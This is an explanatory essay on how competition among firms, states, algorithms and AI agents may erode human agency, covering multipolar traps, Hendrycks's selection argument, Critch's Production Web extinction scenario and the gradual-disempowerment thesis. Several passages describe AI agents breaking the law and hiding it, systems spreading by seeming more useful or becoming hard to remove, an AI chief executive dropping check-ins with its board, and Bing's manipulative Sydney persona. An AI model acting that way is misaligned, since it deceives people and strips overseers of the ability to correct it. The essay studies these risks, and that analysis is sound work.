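# Human agency among competing institutions, algorithms and AI systems

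## What the competing optimisers are and what human agency means

Human agency is people's power to form their own aims and to affect what happens. Companies, states, ranking and pricing algorithms and, increasingly, AI agents also push events in directions that no single person chose. None of these can overrule all the rest, so they compete for customers, territory, attention and computing power. Economists, philosophers and writers on AI governance disagree about how this competition affects ordinary people. Some expect it to eliminate whatever does not help a competitor win, including human welfare. Others think institutions have served people mostly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and may stop once machines do that work. More hopeful writers expect people to stay in control through AI systems loyal to them, or expect rival powers to keep one another in check. Others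 see a common authority or a binding agreement as the only way out. Much of this disagreement comes from different views of what is competing and what people could lose.

### What counts as an optimiser

An optimiser is anything that reliably steers outcomes towards some measure, such as profit, votes, clicks or an AI system's training objective. It does not need a mind. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an optimising system in physical terms, as one that tends to move from a wide set of starting states into a much smaller set, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

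The essay's first example is a few lines of code that find the square root of two. The program starts with a guess, x = 1, and a measure of error, (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals two. At each step it computes the slope of the error, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of that slope from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone interrupts the program partway through and sets x to 3, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses move back towards 1.414. Similarly, if someone knocks down a wall overnight, a building crew puts it up again in the morning.

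Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, had earlier defined optimisation as some part of the world ending up in a state that an agent ranks highly and that would rarely arise by chance. That definition requires identifying an agent first, so the robustness test is better suited to markets, where nobody is in charge. One drawback of the test is that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though only weakly, since a small fence can stop it. Robustness also matches people's experience of trying to change an outcome, as when they win one fight with a bank or a platform and find a year later that the result has drifted back.

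Institutions are the oldest of these optimisers. Managers and ministers steer them with orders and incentives, such as a bonus tied to sales. Selection pressure steers them from outside. It is the tendency of competition to increase the share of actors whose traits help them grow or survive. A firm that loses money for long enough closes, or a rival buys it, and a government that loses a war or an election falls. Nobody has to intend this selection, and it also acts on traits that no manager chose.

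Algorithmic systems have narrower targets. A ranking system orders posts by the predicted chance of a click, a pricing system adjusts a fare to raise revenue, and a credit-scoring system estimates the chance that a borrower will default. Engineers pick the measure, and training finds settings that score well on it, often by the same downhill steps as in the square-root program but adjusting millions or billions of numbers instead of one. *The ground of optimization* does not count a fixed face-recognition network as an optimising system, because it turns an input into an output and stops. By the same reasoning, a frozen ranking model is not an optimiser on its own. The optimiser is the whole loop: the model, the users whose clicks become new data, the engineers who retrain it and the company that pays them.

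AI agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that pursue a task over many steps, such as writing software or negotiating a purchase. Developers shape them through training, whoever deploys them adds instructions, and customers select among them by switching products. An agent is aligned with a person or body when it does what that person or body wants. Calling an agent "aligned" therefore means little without specifying with whom, since the user, the vendor and the government may all want different things.

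The essay uses "retargetability" to mean how easily someone can give such a system a new target. Changing a few memory registers gives a robot a different goal, while a tree would need new genes in every cell to grow leaves of another shape. An AI agent is similar to the robot, because a new line of instructions can redirect it. A ranking algorithm needs a new measure and retraining. A firm may need new owners or a new law. A market has no single place where anyone could make the change, which is one reason people who dislike what markets produce so often feel there is nobody to talk to.

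### How a board can decide against its own reasons

An institution's decisions may not follow from what its members think, even when everyone is honest and the votes are fair. Suppose three directors agree that their company should repair its plant if, and only if, the plant is unsafe and repair is affordable. They vote as follows.

| Director | The plant is unsafe | Repair is affordable | Repair it |
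|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board as a whole holds three inconsistent positions: that the plant is unsafe, that it can afford the repair, and that it will not repair the plant. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) traces it to a puzzle that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges. If the board votes on the conclusion, it contradicts its own findings. If it votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, the company repairs the plant against the judgement of two directors out of three. The board could also keep the refusal and drop a premise, for example by officially finding the repair unaffordable although most directors think the company can afford it.

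In Pettit's own, starker workplace example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for safety equipment. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the equipment works and whether the loss is bearable. Each employee answers no to a different question, so each opposes the sacrifice. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so a vote on the premises commits the group to a plan that none of its members supports. A group can also get into this position without voting on everything at once. A board that settles one premise in March and another in June can find in September that its past decisions commit it to an answer most directors reject.

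Better voting rules do not remove the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their earlier proof that no procedure for combining judgements can meet a few modest conditions and always yield consistent results. Roughly, the procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual views, count every member equally and treat every proposition by the same rule. Real boards routinely break these conditions, for instance by deferring to a chair, which restores consistency by giving some people's reasons more weight than others'.

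Pettit argues that groups which discipline their reasoning in this way are agents in their own right. A sceptic can answer that people vote strategically. Director B, who opposes the repair and sees where a premise vote is heading, can vote that the plant is safe. The majority for "unsafe" then disappears and B gets the desired outcome, so an individual's choice still explains the result. This is a fair objection to the claim about group minds, but it doesn't help the people who work in the plant, whose employer has now recorded a finding of safety that two of its three directors do not believe.

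### Corporations as slow artificial intelligences

If institutions can act on reasons that nobody in them holds, they could be called artificial minds. The best-known version of this idea comes from the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross, whose talk to a hackers' congress, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), describes companies as "very old, very slow AIs". Stross argues that companies are artificial, have goals, are treated by the law as persons, and can replace any employee, including the chief executive. Every company must bring in revenue or fail, so companies with different purposes end up using the same means. Stross thinks this explains lobbying, the capture of regulators by the industries they regulate, and the continued growth of the car economy even though road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year.

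Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, had already argued that corporations are intelligent agents with which people share the planet, and that the pressing task is to define the rights and duties of both. The economist DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, extends the idea to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. A market, for example, performs a kind of computation when it turns scattered knowledge about what people want and what is scarce into prices that guide production. DeLong's version is more useful than Stross's because it is less angry. He holds that modern societies would collapse without these systems, but that they can terrify anyone caught up in them, because the impersonality and scale that make them powerful also make them hard to hold to account.

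In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues against the comparison mostly on grounds of ability. Large companies do far better than any individual at work that splits into many parallel pieces. For example, no single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. On work that does not split, they do about as well as their best employee. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its strongest Go player and would still have lost to the world champion. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, a video on the same question, makes the point with the computer game StarCraft, where a team of decent players sharing one army loses to a single very good player.

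The Arbital page lists further limits on companies. A company's decisions are limited by how fast its staff can think. It cannot copy its best employee, whereas an AI system could run many copies of itself in near-perfect coordination. It also lacks unity of purpose, since executives fear prison, employees have lives of their own, and even people at a tobacco company would balk at an order to destroy everything, including themselves. It operates among governments, rivals and a public that are at least as clever as it is.

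These limits matter when judging how dangerous a superintelligent machine might be, but they don't undermine Stross's main observation that an organisation can pursue a measure its members would not endorse and can bend the rules meant to restrain it. Problems arise when someone uses the comparison behind that observation to judge the danger from such a machine. Katja Grace, for example, has cited the record of corporations as a reason to doubt the basic argument for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the test should use states, because they are the most powerful human organisations.

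The Arbital list may also become outdated, because almost every limit on it is a limit of human staff. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years to build and can't be copied directly, while a firm can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing. A company that hands its work to AI agents would no longer be limited by slow human thinking or by expertise it can't copy, and perhaps not by employees who would have objected either. The description "slow AI" would fit such a company poorly, mainly because it would no longer be slow.

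### One authority, a few rivals or a crowd

The effect of competition on people also depends on the number of competitors. At one extreme, there is no competition at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI system, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom stresses that a singleton can contain great variety, as a liberal state does.

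A world is multipolar when several powerful actors compete and none can overrule all the others. The term covers two different situations. When there are only a few rivals, each can watch the others, and its best move depends on what it expects them to do, so threats, bargains and treaties make sense. In a very large population of competing AI systems, one member's restraint has no noticeable effect, and selection mostly determines which behaviours spread. Multipolar traps, in which each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, can occur in both situations, but a few rivals can at least negotiate with each other.

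Whether a few rivals are reduced to one depends partly on how long the leader's head start is compared with the time AI capability takes to double. Suppose capability doubles at a steady rate and the second-placed developer follows the leader's path after a delay. The leader's advantage is then 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. With a delay of three months and a doubling every six, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, which gives it a commercial advantage but not dominance. With a doubling every week, the same delay makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. Arbital's scenario for a runaway AI resembles this second case, with a rival only two months behind by the calendar but unable to catch up because the leading system thinks so fast. If each round of improvement needs new chips and a training run lasting months, the leader's advantage is probably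 closer to the smaller figure.

### Three levels of agency, and two ways to lose it

A courier who delivers meals through an app exercises agency at the level of personal choice when she decides which shifts to work and how to spend a free evening. Agency at the level of bargaining power depends on what a person or group can withhold that a more powerful actor needs. The company would not notice if she logged off on Friday at seven, but it would notice if every courier in the city did. She can also exercise agency at the level of collective decisions by voting for a council that sets a minimum rate per delivery. A person can have a lot of agency at one level and little at another. The courier may choose freely among offers that are all bad, with no leverage to improve them and no party willing to take up the matter.

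Personal choice includes forming aims as well as pursuing them. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so satisfaction is an unreliable measure of agency. For example, a video feed can satisfy a desire for more videos that the feed itself created.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, or even grow richer, while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. Suppose people receive 60% of all income, their income doubles, and the economy grows twentyfold because AI systems trade mostly with one another. People now receive 6%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supply chains for the goods people need decline. If incomes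 double while the prices of food, rent and heating triple, people can buy only two-thirds of the necessities they bought before, even if entertainment is nearly free.

Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if nobody's life got worse, because people could no longer direct resources to ends of their choosing. Someone who cares only about living standards may not mind that, but relative loss can become absolute loss for scarce things. A small share of a huge economy buys plenty of anything factories can mass-produce, but land near a city or a politician's attention goes to the highest bidder.

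Both terms describe people as a whole, so they hide large differences among them. Power concentration is the outcome in which a few people keep control and most lose it. Humanity's share of income could hold steady while a few hundred owners collected nearly all of it.

### Who competes at the end of 2026

A few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to the most capable AI models but keep the models on their own computers. Behind them are many more open-weight developers, who publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The newsletter Interconnects, reviewing the open-weight boom of 2025, counted only four substantive providers of closed models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

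Open-weight models are months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no clear trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

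Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap for cyber skills alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison over 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores make open models look better than they are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they have not released. Three months is therefore best treated as a low estimate. Even if the gap is ten months, open models are close behind the leaders, and once a developer has published a model's weights, no company or government can recall every copy.

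A few rival organisations train the strongest models, and a very large number of agents run on them. The governments of the United States and China have power over both, and also compete with each other. They can tax a company, license it, cut off its chips or forbid its product, but they do not always use these powers. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

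## The view that competition removes whatever does not help to win

A government that restrains its AI companies may lose ground to one that does not, and a company that restrains itself may lose customers. On one view, this pressure eventually removes everything that does not help an actor win, including leisure, honesty, art and human control, even if nobody wants that result. The best-known statement of this view is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He borrows the god Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg as a name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay of people stuck in bad equilibria, meaning outcomes that no one can improve by changing course alone.

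In one example, rats on an island spend their spare time making art while food is plentiful. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, some give up art to search for food, and fewer of their young starve. After enough generations there are no artists left, and the rats are as hungry as before. In the general pattern Alexander describes, competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who do so grow, and the rest copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up roughly level with their rivals again, but without the thing they gave up.

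Alexander names four things that have held this process back. Resources are sometimes abundant, as they were for the first rats. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves his slaves gets little work from them. Companies and politicians often win by pleasing customers and voters. People also coordinate through laws and customs. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, which would leave only coordination.

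### A trap with two firms

Suppose two insurers use AI systems to decide claims, and each can keep or drop human review of the decisions. Both think the review is worth having, but it costs money and delays payment. The table shows each firm's payoff, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. A does better by dropping in both cases, so game theorists call dropping the dominant strategy. B faces the same choice. In this simplest form of a multipolar trap, both firms drop their reviews and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping them.

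A fine of 2 for dropping the review reverses the result. Dropping it now brings A 2 or 0, while keeping it brings 3 or 1, so A does better by keeping it whatever the other firm does. Any fine above 1 would work if inspectors caught every offender, because dropping the review never gains a firm more than 1. If they catch fewer than half, the average fine per offender falls below 1, and dropping the review is again the better choice. This is why people who want a binding agreement between AI powers emphasize enforcement so strongly.

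The table leaves out the insurers' customers. If the insurers were choosing between high and low prices, the same numbers would fit a price war, in which customers gain what the firms lose. An agreement to escape it would be an illegal cartel. A trap for competitors harms other people only when those people also valued what the competitors gave up, as customers value a check on wrongly refused claims.

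Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that niceness can win if they are just 95% selfish. On the simplest reading, that much concern for others can outweigh a small competitive advantage, but not one as large as in the insurers' case. Suppose A counts each unit of B's payoff as worth 0.05 of its own. If B keeps its review, keeping is worth 3.15 to A and dropping is worth 4.05. A would keep its review only if it cared about B's payoff more than half as much as its own. But if dropping alone brought in 3.05 instead of 4, A would keep its review, because keeping would be worth 3.15 and dropping 3.10.

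Traps also require competitors who regret the outcome. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate traps from a harder problem, in which some values do worse in competition than others. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so each has a reason to sign a treaty. Carlsmith contrasts them with "locusts", imagined agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. Locusts have no reason to sign because they want to race. Someone stronger would have to stop them, and Carlsmith finds it frightening too how much control that might take.

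### The selection argument

Ordinary differences in growth can be enough for competition to remove whatever does not help to win, even if no competitor is unusual. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases this argument on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to ideas, companies or software.

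In a simple example, two groups of firms start out equal in size. One reinvests nearly everything and grows at 10% a year. The other spends more on human purposes, such as long holidays, and grows at 8%. After t years the slower group's share of the total is 1 / (1 + (1.10/1.08)ᵗ), which is about 29% after 50 years, 14% after 100 and 1% after 250. No firm fails. After 50 years the slower group is 47 times its original size, so its members are much richer and have lost only their share of influence.

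Hendrycks appeals to a general formula for this process, the Price equation. If z is a firm's value for some trait and w is the factor by which the firm grows, the average of z changes by Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄, where w̄ is average growth. The first term measures selection, and it is negative when firms with more of the trait grow more slowly. The second measures changes within firms. Suppose the slower group spends 20% of its income on human purposes, the faster group spends 10%, and neither changes its percentage. The average starts at 15%. Selection lowers it by about 0.05 of a percentage point in the first year, and to 11.4% after a century. Selection alone can never lower it below 10%, because it only changes the relative sizes of existing firms, so spending can fall to zero only if some firm keeps trying lower figures.

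In Hendrycks's account, AI development produces such variety because there are many AI systems and customers adapt them to different tasks. One firm may tell its agents not to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells them not to get caught. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs and imitate whatever sells. Systems also spread at different rates. An agent told only not to get caught has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it.

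Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to, as a cuckoo does by laying eggs in another bird's nest. An agent might spread by seeming more useful than it is or by becoming hard to remove. A company is more likely to keep a system tied into its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and even calls AI systems selfish if they help people build cleverer systems that are harder to understand, since this reduces human control.

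Software can also go through generations much faster than companies can. If the growth rates above were weekly instead of yearly, the slower group's share would fall to 14% in under two years.

Hendrycks's historical cases support different conclusions. Microsoft used its monopoly to push people towards its browser, Internet Explorer, but users left because it was slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022, and its replacement uses the same underlying technology as a rival browser, Google's Chrome. Here selection worked through imitation and gave users what they wanted. The history of AI looks less reassuring. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn from data, which are more capable and much harder to understand.

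These cases differ in what the people choosing could see and what they cared about. Users noticed when a browser failed to load a page, but a manager whose costs have fallen may not notice that an AI agent broke the law to cut them.

### What a long competition might leave

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which competition keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but eliminates every kind of being that people care about. In one, minds that run as software hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until nothing conscious remains. In another, minds that do nothing but work displace those that spend time on play.

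Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on multipolar outcomes. *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, describes a scenario in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute. For instance, if an AI worker costs $2 an hour to run, a person offering the same work cannot charge more, even if $2 does not buy enough food. The owners of capital, which includes the AI systems, receive all the income.

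The same chapter predicts rapid population growth if newly created minds can draw on a common pool of resources. If one program and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be over a billion of them after 30 days, and each one's share of the pool would shrink accordingly. Requiring parents to provide for their offspring from their own resources would prevent this.

*Superintelligence 18*, from the same guide, describes how the minds themselves might outsource so much of their thinking that they stop being distinct individuals, and might lose conscious experience if it does not help them earn wages. *Takeoff & Takeover* (Raemon, 2022) quotes Bostrom's description of the resulting society as a "Disneyland with no children."

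Parts of this picture are open to doubt. *Superintelligence 18* questions whether people would end up poor, since anyone who owned some capital, kept it and did not have too many descendants would do quite well. This would not help people who own nothing. Carlsmith questions whether competition would eliminate consciousness. Even beings that care only about competing would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness may come with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself. If so, competition could not remove it to save resources. Nobody knows whether that is true, and a conscious world could still contain a great deal of suffering.

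### Critch's Production Web

Bostrom's scenarios depend on competition among artificial minds. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), begins with ordinary companies buying office software. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant and one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group arrives even though different people lead at different times. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away.

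Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web. Technology companies start selling software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, work processes and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all their work. Firms without it fall behind because its users make deals faster, so it spreads through nearly every industry. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing begin trading with one another and eventually need no supplies from outside the group. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payments.

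Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies' aims do not include human survival, everyone depends on the factories, which are also well defended. The companies go on to use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, and humanity dies out.

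Critch tells three slow versions of the story and one fast one, and all four end in extinction. In version 1a, managers are the first to automate their jobs. In 1b, engineers automate theirs first, using coding assistants, and the management software comes later. In 1c, some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. But a few countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then follow or lose importance. In the fast version, 1d, automated trading organisations strike deals with almost every major company within five months.

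Critch wrote all of these endings, so their similarity is not evidence that the real world would behave this way, but comparing them isolates a shared cause. Companies that produce faster displace slower ones, whichever company automates first. Critch calls this pressure a control loop, meaning that it corrects departures from the path, much as the friends' shared plan brings back the straggler. The same reasoning applies to countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation. A false alarm can start the final war whether a machine launches the missiles or an official launches them on the machine's advice.

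Correcting one company would therefore not stop the process. If a court made one member of the web bring back human managers, that company might need a week to agree a contract that its rivals could agree in an hour. Its customers would leave, and the other companies would continue trading. Making its AI systems more obedient might not help either, because the owners face the same pressure. Critch made this point to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects companies run by aligned AI to keep serving their shareholders. In Critch's example, a board tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down, and the system obeys. Every board would prefer that they all keep the meetings, so the boards are in the same position as the two insurers.

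Critch would change both companies and the conditions under which they compete. The first change is to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. The second is to reduce the pressure on companies to produce to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways for them to deal with one another. Critch considers both changes arguably necessary, but admits that nobody has yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any particular industry. Some self-sustaining processes could also protect people. Critch endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, which might keep up with the technology better than a single agency could.

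Competition alone does not explain the ending of the Production Web. Its companies follow opaque objectives that their software acquired in training and that leave out human survival. Competition can explain why companies automate quickly, but not why a company would go on making machine parts while its owners ran out of water. Either the developers failed to give the software objectives that included the owners' welfare, or the owners gave up the means of correcting it in order to keep up with competitors. The second explanation is closer to Critch's point, but the story does not show owners continuing to make that choice once they know it could kill them.

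### How strong the pressure is

Selection works best on large populations. Among thousands of firms, luck roughly averages out, so a two-percentage-point difference in growth shows up over time. One lawsuit or failed product can change the relative sizes of three AI companies more than decades of slightly faster growth. The AI researcher Beren Millidge also expects competition to favour those who learn to cooperate.

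Slow turnover also weakens selection, because it gives other forces time to act. In the earlier example of firms growing at 10% and 8% a year, suppose that each year 1% of the faster group switches to the slower group's habits after a strike, a change of owner or a new law. The slower group's share then settles at about 55% instead of falling towards zero. If the faster group grew at 30% a year, perhaps because AI systems ran it, the same 1% would leave the slower group with only 6%. The argument is therefore much more convincing where the gap in growth is large. Firms usually switch in the other direction too, since struggling firms copy successful ones.

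Selection also requires variation. If a developer made a million copies of one AI system, and each copy passed on exactly the same goals to its successors, those copies would have no differences in goals for selection to act on. Companies can't pass on their goals this exactly, because new managers bring new aims, but a computer can copy a file perfectly and check the result. Hendrycks expects customers to reintroduce variety by adapting systems to their own purposes, and developers with different goals would still compete with one another. Perfect copying would also preserve any bad goals in the original system.

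Things that do not help anyone win often survive competition. A firm with loyal customers can pay for a beautiful headquarters or a pointless project for years without going bankrupt. Customers can also reward restraint. If they paid the insurers a premium of 2 for claims that a person had reviewed, keeping the review would be the dominant strategy, as it is with the fine. Critch acknowledges policy research showing that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on standards instead of the bottom. But customers can pay such a premium only if they can tell whether a review took place and have money to spend. If wages collapse, as Bostrom expects, fewer customers will have that money.

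Much of the argument already applies to firms without advanced AI. Firms and states fall into traps, and companies differ, keep their routines and grow at different rates. The early steps of the Production Web require only useful software and managers who fear falling behind. The later steps require machines that can do all the work in a supply chain and redesign their own software without people checking it. Companies still depend on staff who can refuse an order and customers who can buy elsewhere.

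The strongest conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is that selection, not human intentions, will mostly determine what future AI systems are like. This conclusion requires systems that can copy and modify themselves and obtain their own computing power. Until systems can do this, people choose which ones to run, and the systems that spread are those people pay for. These could still include an agent that breaks the law and hides it well.

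## The view that institutions serve people only while they need them

Customers can influence which AI systems spread only while they have money to spend, and most people get their money from work. Employers pay wages because they need the work done. Governments run schools and courts partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this need is the main reason institutions have served people as well as they have, and that machines that do the same work better and more cheaply would remove it. The paper appeared in January 2025 and later at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its scenario does not require any AI system to rebel, or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

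The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
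5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to direct resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

### Votes and dependence

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. Explicit alignment comes from people's deliberate efforts to steer it, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work for it. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's dependence on people, and nobody has to intend it. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money by doing useful work for someone else.

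Suppose a school programme costs a government 5 million, and its pupils later pay an extra 7 million in tax on their wages. A finance minister who cares nothing about children would still fund it. If machines did most of the work those pupils would have done, the extra tax might fall to 1 million. The programme would then lose the government 4 million and survive only if voters or officials wanted it for its own sake.

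Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more than elections, even in democracies. Governments cannot force everyone to pay taxes and obey the law all the time, so they rely on most people to cooperate willingly. Implicit alignment is hard to notice because no society has been without it. It is also hard to test because nobody has observed a modern state that could manage without its people. The closest examples are states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

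### Wages, demand and delegated decisions

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. People therefore do much of the producing and most of the buying. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. A calculator still needed someone to decide what to calculate. AI systems can increasingly do that too, so they may also compete for the jobs displaced workers would have moved to.

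In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. While many tasks still require people, cheaper machines for the rest can make each worker more valuable. Once too few of those tasks remain to keep everyone busy, workers compete for them and pay falls. Rising wages in the early years of automation would therefore not refute the argument, but this also makes the argument harder to check in time.

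Lower wages change what the economy produces. Suppose output is 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If automation doubles output to 200 while labour's share falls to 15%, workers receive 30, half as much as before, and owners receive 170. A builder who used to put up flats for workers may then find more business building data centres.

The owners in this example are people, so power has thus far only moved from some people to others. For humanity as a whole to lose control, owners must also hand over decisions about whom to hire, what to buy and where to invest. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners to do this, as it pushes the companies in Critch's Production Web. Owners may try to supervise the AI systems, but the systems could do far more than anyone could follow. This step is the most contested part of the economic argument. The researcher Tom Davidson,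 for example, objects that people whose AI systems are loyal to them need not lose control.

Existing rules could speed up the change. A firm that employs people must observe minimum wages and safety standards and often pay social security contributions. AI systems carry few such costs, so laws that protect workers also give firms a reason to replace them. Expectations could speed up the change too. Students who think software will soon read X-rays may decide against training as radiologists. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to hire and a stronger reason to buy the software, even if it is not yet as good as a radiologist.

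Automation also weakens the ways people deliberately steer an economy. A strike puts little pressure on an employer if AI systems can take over the work. An industry that struggles to recruit because people find it harmful could use AI systems instead. Consumers could still boycott it, but a boycott has less effect when consumers account for a smaller share of spending.

### Culture that can spread without people

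Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and beliefs that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, like a recipe or a good way of settling disputes. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now both kinds needed people to carry them, which limited their harm, because a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This limit was loose, since ideologies have led people to commit genocide. But if AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what a society reads, a belief could keep spreading however badly it harmed people.

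A small example is Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The harm was slight, and developers now usually adjust their products to suppress the persona. Sydney shows that AI models can pass on a cultural pattern and that companies can suppress one that embarrasses them, though they would have less reason to suppress one that kept customers subscribed.

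People also have good reasons to bring AI into their private lives. An AI companion can offer unlimited patience at three in the morning every night, which few friends can. AI tutors and therapists can reach people who could not afford human ones. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, avoiding it puts people at a disadvantage, much as going to court without a lawyer does. Societies learn to resist harmful technologies, as they learned to distrust spam email, but slowly, and AI may produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people can recognise them.

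Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In a similar future, people might make more music and films than today but have little effect on which ideas shape the next generation.

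### Taxes, soldiers and law

States have needed their people for money, labour and defence. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to share power. A government has to educate people to get a skilled workforce and offer soldiers something in return to get a willing army. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. If taxes on AI companies paid for most public spending, a government would have less to gain from its citizens' education and goodwill.

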